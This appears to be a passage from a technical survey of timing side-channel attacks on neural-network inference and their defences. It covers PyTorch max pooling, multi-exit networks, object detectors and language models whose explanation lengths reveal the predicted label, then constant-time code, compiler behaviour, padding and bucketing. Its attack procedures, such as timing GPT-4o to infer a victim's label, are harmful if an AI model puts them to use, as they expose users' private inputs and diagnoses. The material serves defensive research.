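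Networks without the extra training leaked much less about these properties. Even when the observer knew the exit exactly, the best of three simple methods had an average F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.73 for the manipulated networks. F1 combines the share of flagged images that have the property with the share of images with the property that are flagged. Without manipulation, a network's exits depend on how hard each image is for the network's own task, which may have little to do with a person's ethnicity or age.

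An enclave offers protection from the provider, but layers run more slowly in it, which makes the exits easier to tell apart. The smallest gap between exits grew from 0.26 milliseconds on the GPU to 1.04 milliseconds in the enclave. A distant eavesdropper would have more trouble than the provider, who times queries on the server. With 1 millisecond of noise, a single timing would identify the correct one of two equally likely exits only 55 percent of the time if they were 0.26 milliseconds apart, and 70 percent of the time if they were 1.04 milliseconds apart.

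### Language models that explain their answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Mirage* (2026) gives the response time for N tokens as

response time = TTFT + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N,

where TTFT is the time to the first token and each ITL is the wait for one more. If each further token takes 20 milliseconds, an answer that is 30 tokens longer takes 0.6 seconds longer. (The speed is an assumption for the sake of the sum.)

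Many services use language models as classifiers and ask for an explanation after the label. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, found that the explanation is often longer for one label than for the other. In one task, Gemma2-9B judged whether two arguments supported the same position, and it wrote more when the answer was "not similar".

They tested 12 tasks with two possible labels each. The attacker submits 100 inputs of each class and fits a line, threshold = α × input length + β, that best separates the two labels by the number of output tokens. The attacker then guesses the label of a victim's answer from the side of the line it falls on. The success rate is the average of the two labels' precision, the share of guesses of each label that are right, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

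The few worked examples in each prompt had a large effect. When their explanations were equally long for both labels, exact token counts gave success rates of 63 to 67 percent on Gemma2-9B. The rate rose to 79 percent when the examples had three sentences for the label the model already tended to explain at greater length and one sentence for the other. Examples that went against this tendency lowered the rate to about 55 percent. A developer who happens to write longer explanations for one label can therefore cause much of the leak without noticing.

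When Zhang and colleagues replaced token counts with response times measured on their own machine, the average rate for the 12 tasks fell only from 79 to 76 percent. (These averages come from the detailed results. The study's introduction gives 81.4 and 79.7 percent.)

Timing OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet was harder. The correlation between its token counts and response times was only 0.37, compared with 0.987 or more for the models on the researchers' own machines. The time per token varied more than twofold with the load on the servers, while network delay varied by about 30 percent. The attacker therefore sent test requests every minute from the same city as the victim to measure the recent speed, and used it to convert each response time into a token count. The attack's success rate averaged 74.7 percent over five days.

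This result appears to come from the most revealing prompts, whose examples favoured the model's own tendency. Exact token counts gave 86.9 percent for GPT-4o on five tasks with such prompts. The study reports no timing result for neutral prompts, where even exact counts revealed much less.

The leak concerns the predicted class because the model writes the label first and then justifies it, so the length of the explanation depends on the label the user receives, even if that label is wrong.

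An eavesdropper may not need the time, because the size of an encrypted reply also shows roughly how long the explanation is. Timing would matter more if the service hid the size or did not send all the text the model wrote. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and Gu and colleagues report that a single prompt can trigger tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A service using such a model could take much longer on some inputs even if it returned only a one-word label. Zhang and colleagues tested models without this kind of reasoning.

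They also inferred which language a user was translating into, since some languages need more tokens for the same amount of text. With a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon, they used 50 timed requests to identify the language with an average precision of 83 percent for the model Tower. Guessing among the nine languages would give about 11 percent. With exact token counts instead of timings, precision was 48 percent after one request and 82.5 percent after 50.

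Some newer studies infer what a user asked about by combining timing with packet sizes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on encrypted traffic from 28 commercial language models to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text, with 76.7 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

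Their data contain only ten prompts of each kind, each sent to ten models 100 times. As with the repeated images in the PyTorch study, a classifier could score well by recognising individual prompts, unless the researchers tested it on prompts it had not seen. Neither study tries to recover a label the model assigned, so the work on explanation lengths is closer to class leakage.

### How the three leaks compare

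The table compares these programs with the pooling branch. The figure for language models uses the assumed speed of 20 milliseconds per token.

| Program | Difference in time | Timings in the tests | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 1.6–32 µs between contrasting images | 50,000 per prediction | The class of a batch of images |
| Object detector | Grows with the number of boxes; some tiled images take over 75 s | One per image, but hundreds of images to recognise a training set | How many boxes the network proposed, and how confident it was |
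| Multi-exit network | At least 0.26 ms between exits on a GPU | One on the server; averages of 5 or 10 in the reference data for the network tests | The exit, and from it a guess at the class |
| Language model with explanations | 0.6 s for 30 extra tokens | One, plus regular tests of the server's speed | Which of two labels the model chose |

More timings help less with these programs than with max pooling. Averaging removes noise from the network and the server, but an early-exit model normally sends the same scan to the same exit. Once the observer knows the exit, timing that scan again adds nothing, and the remaining errors come from scans of benign and malignant moles that leave at the same exit. The observer can do better only with several inputs of the same class, such as consecutive readings from one sensor. A language model's explanation can vary in length when the same question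 is repeated, so repeated queries might help a little, but a clinic would rarely have a reason to send them.

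## Rewriting operators to run in constant time

A provider can stop the pooling leak by removing the "if" from the loop. Shukla and colleagues did this in PyTorch's two-dimensional max pooling for ordinary processors, replacing the four-line branch with six lines that do the same work for every number. Their attack then did little better than guessing. But the new code gives different results from the old in two cases, and it doesn't meet the formal definition of constant-time code.

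### The patch, line by line

The patch puts the two candidates for the maximum into an array and uses the result of a comparison to pick one. With the array renamed `pair` and the syntax slightly simplified, it reads:

```
pair[0] = val;
pair[1] = maxval;
maxval = pair[val < maxval];
pair[0] = index;
pair[1] = maxindex;
maxindex = pair[val < maxval];
```

In C++, a comparison evaluates to 1 if true and 0 if false, so its result can be used as an array index. If the new number is smaller than the current maximum, the third line reads `pair[1]` and keeps the current maximum. Otherwise, it reads `pair[0]` and takes the new number. The last three lines do the same for the positions.

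Take a window with the numbers 3, 7, 7 and 2 at positions 0 to 3, and a maximum that starts at minus infinity:

| New number | Contents of the array | Comparison | Maximum | Position (patch) | Position (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, −∞ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7, 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7, 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The original loop updates its running maximum twice in this window. The patched loop assigns both variables four times, as it would for any four numbers. In any 3×3 window, it would assign them nine times.

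### Ties and NaN values

Both loops find the same maximum in this example, but the original stores the position of the first 7 and the patch stores the position of the second. This is because the original replaces the old number only if the new one is strictly larger, while the patch also replaces it if the two are equal.

Ties don't affect a classifier's prediction, because it doesn't depend on the position of the maximum. In training, the framework sends its correction to the stored position, which the rewrite may have changed. Most ties after ReLU are between zeros, where the change is harmless because ReLU blocks corrections to numbers it has set to zero. Ties between positive numbers occur mainly in flat areas such as a clear sky. Some networks that outline objects also use the position during prediction, to put each maximum back where it came from when they enlarge the map. On a medical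 scan, a different position could shift part of an outline by a pixel or two.

NaN values cause a more serious difference. Suppose the window holds 9, NaN, 3 and 2. The original loop accepts the NaN and keeps it, because no later number compares as greater than NaN. The patched loop also accepts the NaN, because "NaN < 9" is false. But "3 < NaN" is also false, so the patched loop replaces the NaN with 3, then keeps 3 over 2. It outputs 3 instead of NaN, which would reveal the fault, or 9, the largest ordinary number.

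In the patched loop, a single NaN survives only if it is the last number in a window. In a 32×32 map with 3×3 windows that move two steps at a time, only 225 of the 961 positions covered by the windows meet this condition. The original loop would preserve a NaN at any of them. Many faults would still show, because a NaN that passes through a 3×3 convolution spreads to a block of nine, and nearly every such block includes the last position of some window. The patch would mostly hide isolated NaNs that arise in the convolution just before the pooling layer. This doesn't affect a model that works properly, but a hospital would want to know if its classifier had started to produce invalid numbers.

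Changing `<` to `<=` looks like an easy repair for the ties, but it would break the positions. By the time the program reaches the last line, `maxval` already holds the larger of the two numbers, so "val <= maxval" is true for any ordinary number and the stored position never changes. A correct version has to make the decision once, before it changes anything:

```
bool take = (val > maxval) | std::isnan(val);
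maxval = take ? val : maxval;
maxindex = take ? index : maxindex;
```

This version treats ties and NaNs exactly as the original does. The single `|` specifies that both tests run every time, whereas the original's `||` skips the second test if the first succeeds. The compiler can still use a jump for the conditional expressions in the last two lines.

The patch also uses one array for both values and positions, and Shukla and colleagues do not give its type. An integer array would drop the fractional parts of the feature map's values. A 32-bit floating-point array can store positions exactly up to 16,777,216, enough for a 4,096×4,096 map. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use to save memory, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, which is too few for the 1,024 positions in a 32×32 map. Adapting the patch to bfloat16 would therefore require a separate array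 for the positions.

### Does the patch run in constant time?

The patched source has no conditional jump inside the window, but the memory address it reads still depends on the comparison. Two images with different feature maps would therefore produce different leakage traces, so the code would not be constant-time under Conoly and colleagues' definition.

This probably has little effect on running time. The two array elements are next to each other and the program has just written both, so the processor should fetch either one about equally fast. But an attacker who could see full memory addresses, like the strongest one Grover and colleagues consider, could still work out the result of every comparison.

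### How much of the leak remained

Shukla and colleagues repeated their measurements with the patched library, with no other processes running and the timer inside the model's code. These are the easiest conditions for an observer. The preprint describes the same patch but reports different pair counts:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy, ordinary network | 99.35% | 12% |
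| Attack accuracy, network trained with differential privacy | 99.25% | 13.2% |
| Pairs separated by the first pooling layer (of 45) | 43 | 7 |
| Pairs separated by the second pooling layer (of 45) | 40 | 14 |
| First pooling layer, preprint | 45 | 25 |
| Second pooling layer, preprint | 44 | 16 |

If the test again had 2,000 rows, 12 percent accuracy is 240 correct answers, compared with about 200 from guessing among ten classes. That is three standard errors above chance, and 13.2 percent is nearly five. Some signal probably remained, although slow changes in the machine's speed could also produce an excess this small.

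The excess would be of little use to an observer. In the earlier model with evenly spaced class averages, the gap between neighbouring classes at 12 percent accuracy is about a hundredth of the gap at 99.35 percent.

The evidence from the pair counts is less clear. Counts of 7 and 14 are still well above the near-zero counts the t-test would produce by chance if the timings were independent.

The pooling loop is probably not the main cause of these remaining differences. The first pooling layer has more than four times as many windows as the second, so a leak in the loop should show up more clearly in the first layer. However, the second layer separated twice as many pairs. Average pooling, which has no such branch, also separated about 20 pairs in the original experiment. A change in the machine's speed between classes could explain all these counts.

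The preprint's counts of 25 and 16 pairs look worse, but both are consistent with no leak at all. Under the preprint's looser rule, chance alone would probably produce about 19 to 22 pairs, and the two counts are close to that range, one above it and one below. The higher count, 25 of 45, is more than the half that the researchers equate with guessing.

Part of the drop in accuracy could be due to extra noise rather than a smaller difference between classes. If the patched loop is slower and its running time varies more, the same difference is harder to detect. Shukla and colleagues do not report the spread of the timings before and after the patch, which would show whether noise contributed to the drop.

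The researchers also caution that the patch only reduces the attack surface, since other operations can still leak "albeit with more effort". The patch covers one routine, but they say developers could easily apply the same change to PyTorch's other max-pooling code.

### What the patch costs

Shukla and colleagues describe the added time as slight, about 1 to 2 milliseconds per inference, but their plot shows individual images taking only 0.66 to 0.82 milliseconds. If both figures refer to the same network, the patch makes each classification take 2.4 to 3.7 times as long.

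The paper does not specify which network takes the extra 1 to 2 milliseconds, but it is probably not the small custom one. That network's two pooling layers took about 0.185 milliseconds in total, so they would have to become 6 to 12 times slower. With the padding assumed earlier, they process about 79,000 numbers per image. At four billion clock cycles per second, the extra time would be 50 to 100 cycles per number, which is a lot for a few assignments to an array that the processor has just used.

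A slowdown of 1 to 2 milliseconds fits a larger network better. The standard AlexNet for images of 224×224 pixels has three max-pooling layers that together process about 795,000 numbers, so the same slowdown would be only 5 to 10 cycles per number. If Shukla and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR photographs to that size for the well-known networks, as people often do, the figure could well come from one of those networks. The preprint doesn't report a slowdown, so the custom network's actual slowdown is unknown.

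### Other ways to select the larger number

Programmers have several ways to write a maximum without a jump, and most of them are cheaper than going through an array.

A conditional move copies a value from one processor register to another only if a condition holds. Grover and colleagues give the example of code that sets x to y if x is smaller. Their replacement loads x and y into two registers, compares them, conditionally moves y over x, and writes the result back to x whether or not it has changed. The instructions and memory addresses are the same every time, so this method meets the formal definition that the array version violates.

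Vector code can make the same selection for several numbers at once, as PyTorch's channels-last version of adaptive max pooling does. Suppose four feature maps have current maximums of 5, 2, 0 and 7, and the next values are 3, 6, 0 and NaN. The program compares all four pairs at once and gets a mask of no, yes, no, yes. It then uses the mask to blend the two sets into 5, 6, 0 and NaN, and to select the positions of the maximums in the same way.

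Supermodel's copy of that code computes the mask once, using the same two tests as the original loop, so it keeps the first position in a tie and preserves NaNs. It avoids both of the patch's errors. Channels-last pooling was also faster than the default in PyTorch's speed tests.

A third approach is to calculate the maximum with arithmetic. For exact numbers,

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|) / 2.

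The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. With a = 3 and b = 7, this is (3 + 7 + 4)/2 = 7. But floating-point numbers have limited precision, so rounding can change the last digits of the result, and very large numbers can overflow to infinity. The formula also doesn't give the position of the larger number.

Another arithmetic version sets m to 1 if the new number is larger and to 0 otherwise, then computes m × val + (1 − m) × maxval. This fails on the first number in PyTorch's loop if the maximum starts at minus infinity, because zero times infinity is NaN. Setting the initial maximum to the first number in the window avoids this, although a later infinity would still produce NaN.

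Selecting a value with bitwise operations avoids problems with rounding and infinities. The program makes a mask of all ones or all zeros and computes (val AND mask) OR (maxval AND NOT mask) on the bit patterns of the two numbers, which gives an exact copy of one of them. Grover and colleagues mention bitwise operations as an alternative to conditional moves.

Many processors also have a single instruction that returns the larger of two numbers. It suits a routine used only for prediction that does not need to record positions. Processors differ in how this instruction handles NaN, so programmers would have to check whether it preserves NaNs as PyTorch does.

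### Finding and replacing branches automatically

Patching one loop by hand leaves every other data-dependent branch in place. Privado, the system that Grover and colleagues built to run neural networks in enclaves, includes a converter that looks for such branches throughout a framework. They applied it to Torch. The converter works in four steps:

1. List every conditional statement in the library's source code, including "if" statements, loop conditions and conditional expressions.
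2. Trace how data flows between functions, and set aside conditions that depend only on public facts such as the size of the network or the image.
3. Mark the user's input and the model's weights as sensitive, and follow every variable calculated from them. This is called taint analysis. Any condition that uses a marked variable could leak.
4. Replace each leaky branch with equivalent code that uses a conditional move.

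Step 4 is simple because all the branches the researchers inspected followed the "assign-or-nothing" pattern. Branches that run different calculations on each side would be much harder to replace, since the program would have to do both calculations every time and discard one result.

The analysis can miss branches, for example in parts of the library written in assembly language. Grover and colleagues therefore recorded every instruction and memory address as the converted models processed the images in their datasets. The traces did not differ between images. This is stronger evidence than a timing test that finds no difference, because noise can't hide a branch from a full trace. However, the evidence covers only the images and models they ran.

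The researchers' checks may also have missed a change in how max pooling treats NaN. The sample replacement they print takes the new number if it is at least as large as the old maximum, or if either is NaN. A window of 9, NaN, 3 and 2 would therefore give 3, as in the PyTorch patch, whereas Torch's original branch would ignore the NaN and give 9. The researchers compared the code by hand and confirmed that the models' accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal this problem.

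Privado's overhead averaged 17.18 percent across 11 networks, ranging from −27.4 percent for LeNet to 90.4 percent for AlexNet. The average is a poor measure of how much time removing branches adds, because it compares a converted network inside an enclave with an ordinary network outside one. Networks that needed more than about 90 megabytes had to move data in and out of the enclave's memory, while several smaller ones ran faster inside because the enclave's software managed memory more efficiently.

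Grover and colleagues also timed each network in the enclave with its original branches, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Network | Enclave, original branches | Enclave, branches replaced | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.61 s | 0.61136 s | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.88 s | 1.885 s | 0.3% |
| ResNet50 | 6.19 s | 6.207 s | 0.3% |
| DenseNet | 5.60 s | 5.639 s | 0.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.38 s | 0.387 s | 1.8% |

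Replacing the branches increased running time by about 1 percent on average across all 11 networks. The networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which the converter does not need to change. For LeNet, a small network for CIFAR-10 images, the added time was about 0.03 milliseconds, or less than 0.1 milliseconds even allowing for rounding in the published times. The converter replaced branches in both ReLU and pooling, so an increase of 1 to 2 milliseconds from pooling alone would be surprising in a similarly small network.

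Grover and colleagues designed Privado to hide memory accesses, not running time. Privado's converter should also reduce the timing leak from pooling, because removing a data-dependent branch removes the mispredictions it causes, but Grover and colleagues did not measure this.

### Compilers can put the branch back

Source code written to run in constant time may not do so once compiled. A compiler has to preserve a program's results but not its running time, so it may replace a branch-free selection with a conditional jump if it estimates that the jump will be faster.

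Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) gives the example of a table lookup at a secret position. The source code goes through the table and compares each position with the secret one. It turns the result into a mask of all ones or all zeros and combines the mask with the table entry, so that only the wanted entry is kept. Although the code contains no "if", the compiler detected that the mask could have only two values and produced a comparison followed by a conditional jump.

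Compilers break constant-time code in widely used software. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024), a study of cryptographic libraries, concludes that the best current programming techniques are "bound to fail" as compilers keep adding optimisations. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) introduced a tool that tests the compiled program instead of the source, and applied it with six common compilers. Nine of the ten reference programs from a lightweight encryption competition failed, although some of the faults may already have been in the source. The tests supported the constant-time claims of two libraries, BearSSL and libsodium.

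Developers may be able to avoid compiler-introduced leaks without switching to a new compiler. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) examined how two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM, introduce these leaks, and found that a small set of optimisation steps matters most. Switching those steps off would be a simple remedy, but a framework that depends on optimisation for speed would have to measure the slowdown.

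None of these studies tested PyTorch, but the same problem applies to it. The compiler could turn the conditional expressions in a corrected pooling loop back into the original branch, or it could translate the original "if" into conditional moves. The same PyTorch source code may therefore leak in one build and not in another, and the only way to tell is to examine the compiled program. Shukla and colleagues do not report the machine code for either version of their loop.

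### Compiler support for constant-time selection

Cryptographers often write the critical lines in assembly language so that the compiler cannot alter them. This requires separate code for each type of processor. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes an alternative called `__builtin_ct_select`, a built-in function that takes a condition and two values and returns one of the values without a jump. The compiler marks the operation as security-critical and leaves it intact through every optimisation stage.

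The function compiles to a conditional move on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors and to a similar instruction on 64-bit Arm processors. On other processors, it uses bitwise operations like those described above. In a pooling loop, the programmer would call it once for the value and once for the position, with the same condition both times.

In early tests by researchers at ETH Zürich, the function stayed constant-time at every optimisation level they tried and added little running time to most cryptographic operations. Trail of Bits proposed the change to LLVM's developers in August 2025, and it was still under review that December. The company also plans to add functions for constant-time arithmetic and for evaluating a whole expression without branches. The developers of Rust, whose compiler uses LLVM, were considering how to make the selection function available in Rust.

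A framework's developers would still have to find every place that needs the function. They could use taint analysis for that, as Privado does, and then check the compiled program's traces on different images. A compiler update could change the code around the protected selection, so they would have to repeat the check with each release.

### Instructions that take longer on some numbers

Removing jumps does not help with instructions, such as division, whose running time depends on the numbers they operate on. On some processors, addition and multiplication can also take a hundred cycles or more if a number is subnormal, meaning too close to zero for the usual floating-point format (below about 10⁻³⁸ for 32-bit numbers).

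Max pooling only compares and copies numbers, so delays from subnormal numbers are more likely in the convolution and fully connected layers. PyTorch has a setting that treats these numbers as zero on processors that support it. This removes the delay and hardly affects a classifier's answers, because the numbers are so small.

Some processors have a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever numbers they process. Intel has offered one, called Data Operand Independent Timing Mode, since its Ice Lake generation, which is newer than the processors in the PyTorch study. The operating system has to switch it on. Arm has a similar setting called DIT, for data-independent timing, which an ordinary program can switch on itself.

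These modes cover only the instructions the manufacturer lists. Cryptographic code consists mostly of whole-number and bitwise operations, whereas neural networks mainly multiply and add floating-point numbers. A provider would have to check whether the list includes the instructions its model uses and test the effect on speed. The modes also do not hold the processor's clock frequency constant, so they would not stop attacks such as Hertzbleed.

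## Hiding the running time without changing the operators

A provider can leave the operators unchanged and control when it sends each answer. The simplest method, response padding, holds every answer until a fixed time after the request arrived, so all answers take equally long.

### Padding every answer to the slowest case

Padding adds more delay the further the slowest running time is above the average. In the plot of CIFAR-10 timings described earlier, images took between about 0.66 and 0.82 milliseconds, and typically 0.74. Holding every answer until 0.82 milliseconds would add 0.08 milliseconds on average, or 11 percent.

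Padding adds far more delay if the program does different amounts of work for different inputs. Suppose a multi-exit network stops after 2 milliseconds on 60 percent of images, after 5 on 30 percent and after 10 on the remaining 10 percent. Its average time is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 milliseconds. With padding, every client waits 10 milliseconds, 2.7 times the original average. The early exits still save the server work, but clients no longer get faster answers.

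The slowest running time is also hard to determine. If the operating system occasionally interrupts a run so that it takes 10 milliseconds, padding every run to that time would make the small classifier's clients wait more than 13 times as long as before. With a shorter time limit, a few answers would go out late. This is harmless if lateness doesn't depend on the image, but if slow classes miss the limit more often, late answers reveal something about the class.

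The server can start on the next request while it holds an answer back, so padding delays clients without using computing power. But the next request still starts sooner after a fast image than after a slow one, so the limit also has to cover time spent in the queue. Otherwise, one client's delay could depend on another client's image.

Asher and colleagues propose padding as the defence against FeatureBleed. In their tests on hospital records, padding slowed the service by an average of 7.24 percent across the three kinds of hardware, and most of the extra energy was what a machine uses when idle. A worst case only 7 percent above the average suggests that they left rare interruptions out of their measurements. They do not report how accurate the attack was after padding.

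They estimate that disabling zero-skipping would instead use about 25 percent more energy per operation and double the latency. The energy figure comes from the earlier comparison of all-zero and zero-free matrices, so it is an upper limit for real data, which mixes zeros with other values. They give no measurement to support the doubled latency. In the *THOR* timings of Intel's matrix unit, inputs with no zeros took only 39 percent longer than all-zero inputs.

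### What padding hides, and from whom

Someone watching the network sees when a request arrives and when the answer leaves, so padding hides the running time from them as long as no answer is late. The answers should also be the same size, which a provider can ensure by sending fixed-length class numbers instead of names.

Delaying the answer may not hide the running time from another user of the same machine. The script in the PyTorch attack timed the victim's process from start to end, so it would record the padded time if that process waited before ending, but the real time if a separate web server held the answer back. Even if the process itself waits, Linux normally shows other users whether it is running or asleep, which can reveal when the computation finished. The process can hide this by running an empty loop while it waits, but this occupies a core and uses more energy.

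An empty loop does not hide everything either. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2025) points out that GateBleed gets around dummy instructions. The dummy work would therefore have to use the matrix unit in the same way as the layers it replaces.

Padding the response time at the edge of the service cannot stop a provider from spying on its own clients, as in the attack by Tian and colleagues, because the provider can time the model before the padding is added. If the model runs in an enclave, the padding must be real computation inside the enclave, since the provider can see when the enclave goes idle.

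### Releasing answers at a few fixed times

A provider can reduce the wait with bucketing, which means choosing several release times and sending each answer at the next one after it is ready. The number of release times limits how much information the timing reveals.

Let T be the release time of one answer, and let pᵢ be the probability of the ith release time. Observing T cannot give more information about the class than T itself contains, which is its entropy:

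H(T) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ≤ log₂ k bits,

where k is the number of possible release times. Two release times reveal at most one bit per query and four reveal at most two. Over n queries, the limit is n log₂ k.

For the multi-exit network above, with exits that always take exactly 2, 5 and 10 milliseconds, the choices compare as follows:

| Release times | Average latency | Most the time can reveal per query |
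|---|---|---|
| As soon as the answer is ready | 3.7 ms | 1.30 bits |
| 2 and 10 ms | 5.2 ms | 0.97 bits |
| 5 and 10 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.47 bits |
| 10 ms only | 10 ms | 0 bits |

Releasing at 5 and 10 milliseconds is only slightly slower than releasing at 2 and 10, but reveals at most half as much. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) studies the general problem of merging groups of running times by adding delays, to limit the leak without exceeding a set slowdown. The paper proves that finding the best merger is NP-hard if every secret in a group must move together, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. A provider with three exits can still try every option.

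The limit is most useful when there are many classes. With two release times and ten equally common classes, an observer can guess the class correctly from a single query at most 20 percent of the time, because they can name only one class for each release time. But a positive or negative diagnosis contains at most one bit, and two release times could reveal all of it.

The position of the boundary then matters more than the number of release times. Suppose two equally common diagnoses have average running times 20 microseconds apart, each with a standard deviation of 20 microseconds. If the first release comes halfway between the averages, the observer guesses the diagnosis correctly 69 percent of the time, as often as with the precise running time. If it comes 100 microseconds after the slower average, nearly every answer goes out at the first release and the observer learns almost nothing.

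*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) applies a similar idea to whole virtual machines, so customers do not have to change their programs. The system collects a virtual machine's incoming and outgoing messages and releases them only at regular intervals. An outside observer learns at most one bit per interval, and each message takes two or three intervals longer.

If delays are tied to regular ticks of a server clock, someone who sends many requests at different moments can still estimate the running time, because a longer job is slightly more likely to cross a tick, as with the TCP timestamps described earlier. Delays counted from each request's arrival do not have this weakness. Each interval still leaks at most one bit, but a thousand intervals can leak up to a thousand bits.

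### Why random delay is weaker

With random delays, most answers don't have to wait for the slowest case, but an observer can average the delays out. By the earlier sample-size formula, the number of timings needed grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the spread of independent delays only quadruples that number. If the spread is doubled by making each delay twice as long, the average wait also doubles.

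*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) uses the same formula with a lower confidence level of 95 percent. To tell apart two exits 3 milliseconds apart, an observer must time each exit about 770 times if the noise has a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, and about 3,070 times if it is 60 milliseconds.

For small gaps, random delays add much more time than padding. To make an observer collect a million timings per class for a gap of 20 microseconds, the noise needs a standard deviation of 4.7 milliseconds. If the delays follow the upper half of a bell curve, they average 6.2 milliseconds, whereas padding the small classifier took 0.08 milliseconds.

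Even the figure of a million timings overstates the protection. Some delays are close to zero, so the fastest answers take almost the true running time. An observer who compares only the fastest answer for each class would need about 3,000 timings if nothing else varied.

*Auditing Membership Leakages* proposes TimeGuard, which delays each output by an amount computed from a secret number and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the image. The same image always gets the same delay, so an observer cannot average the delay out by repeating a query. TimeGuard is meant to hide which exit an image took, because in one test knowing the exit raised the success rate of a membership inference attack from 72 to 79 percent. With enough delay, TimeGuard removed this advantage. It offers less protection to a batch of different images of one class, because each image has its own delay and the observer can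 average over them.

Random delay has also failed on small chips. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that adds random delays to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. A profiling attack could still identify which function was running. Their constant-time versions of the three functions all took 88 clock cycles on every input tested.

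### Giving every input the same amount of work

Programs that do more work for some inputs can also hide this by doing a fixed amount every time. In an object detector, this means fixing the number of boxes that enter non-maximum suppression. *Overload Latency Attacks on Object Detection for Edge Devices* (2024) finds that suppression time depends almost entirely on how many boxes enter rather than how many survive.

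YOLOv3 proposes 10,647 boxes for an image of 416×416 pixels. Comparing every pair takes about 57 million comparisons, or 0.28 seconds at an assumed five nanoseconds each. If the program keeps only the 300 highest-scoring boxes, it needs 44,850 comparisons, or 0.22 milliseconds. To hide the running time, it would have to add dummy boxes whenever there are fewer than 300 and make every comparison even after deleting a box. With only 300 boxes, the program may miss some objects in a very crowded image.

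According to *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, a constant-time version of the common suppression routine is impractical because the routine's worst case can take minutes or even hours. The paper recommends either faster routines, whose running time varies less, so that padding could hide the variation, or newer detectors that don't use suppression and are about as accurate.

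For a multi-exit network, the provider can make every input leave at the same exit. Kannan and colleagues tested this on a sensor that recognises physical activities. Always stopping at the first exit gave about 83 percent accuracy, while rules that used both exits averaged more than 87 percent. Always running the whole network took about 650 times as much energy, mostly because the sensor had to send data to the server by radio. Without the radio, the drawback of running the whole network is lost speed. In tests by Tian and colleagues, early exits made ordinary VGG-16 networks run 2.16 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 times as fast on faces.

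Kannan and colleagues therefore designed two compromises. One sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, so that all classes exit early about equally often. The other chooses exits at random but favours the choice that the first method would make. An observer of the sensor's encrypted traffic tried to name the most common prediction in each group of ten readings:

| Rule for stopping early | Classifier's accuracy | Observer's accuracy |
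|---|---|---|
| One confidence threshold | 90.2% | 52% |
| A threshold for each class | 89.6% | 18% |
| Random, guided by confidence | 89.2% | 12% |
| Purely random | 86.6% | 12% |

The test had only 50 groups, so the difference between 18 and 12 percent is three groups and could be due to chance. Separate thresholds have a clearer weakness when the data change. On handwritten digits from the original collection, a network with separate thresholds stopped early for about 73 percent of both ones and sevens. On digits from another collection, it stopped early for 97 percent of ones and 55 percent of sevens, so the leak returned. With the guided random rule, the observer still performed close to chance.

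Tian and colleagues also tried two defences against their manipulated networks, random exits and random extra work after each exit. The more either defence reduced the leak, the more of the network's speed advantage it removed.

A language model can return only a fixed-length label, without an explanation. If users need an explanation, the provider can request one of fixed length, but models do not always produce the requested length. Zhang and colleagues requested 60-word explanations in three tasks that leaked heavily. The success rate of the attack using exact token counts fell from 88.2 to 61.9 percent for GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.3 percent, for Gemma2-9B.

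Padding the output works whether or not the model follows instructions. For translation, Zhang and colleagues estimate that delaying faster answers to match the language with the most tokens would slow Tower by 93 percent on average and MBart50 and M2M100 by about 13 percent. Tower would slow more because it needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. Hiding the text's size as well would require 67 percent more text for Tower and 108 percent more for the other two. Padding quickly becomes impractical for models that reason at length before answering, because 10,000 tokens at 20 milliseconds each take more than three minutes.

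### Keeping observers away from the computation

Isolation makes the running time harder to measure without changing it. Hiding other users' processes stops the published PyTorch script, but not an attacker who shares the processor. A dedicated machine stops that attacker too, but it is wasteful for small clients. A clinic that submits 200 scans a day to the small classifier needs only 0.15 seconds of computing a day. A dedicated machine also doesn't protect against an attacker on the network, and may help them because no other clients' jobs add noise to their measurements.

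Another defence is to mix inputs of different classes, since the attack by Shukla and colleagues requires inputs of a single class. The clinic doesn't know the diagnoses in advance, but it can submit scans in random order instead of, say, ward by ward.

Adding unrelated images to a batch of one class does little to hide that class. With the gap and variation of 20 microseconds used above, the total time for 100 scans that share a result differs by 2 milliseconds between the two possible results. Adding 100 scans with random results raises the standard deviation of the total from 0.2 to only 0.3 milliseconds, so the difference remains obvious.

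Mixed batches also protect language models less than they protect image classifiers. Many servers use continuous batching, in which each answer leaves the batch as soon as it is complete. Zhang and colleagues expect that response time will still reveal the answer's length on these servers.

### How suppliers responded

Meta accepted the 2022 pooling report as valid. It said it had discussed the report "at length" but that it fell "below the bar for a monetary reward". Shukla and colleagues later reported the full attack, the results on differential privacy and their patch, but their paper mentions no reply to these. At least one of PyTorch's pooling routines still had the branch in March 2026.

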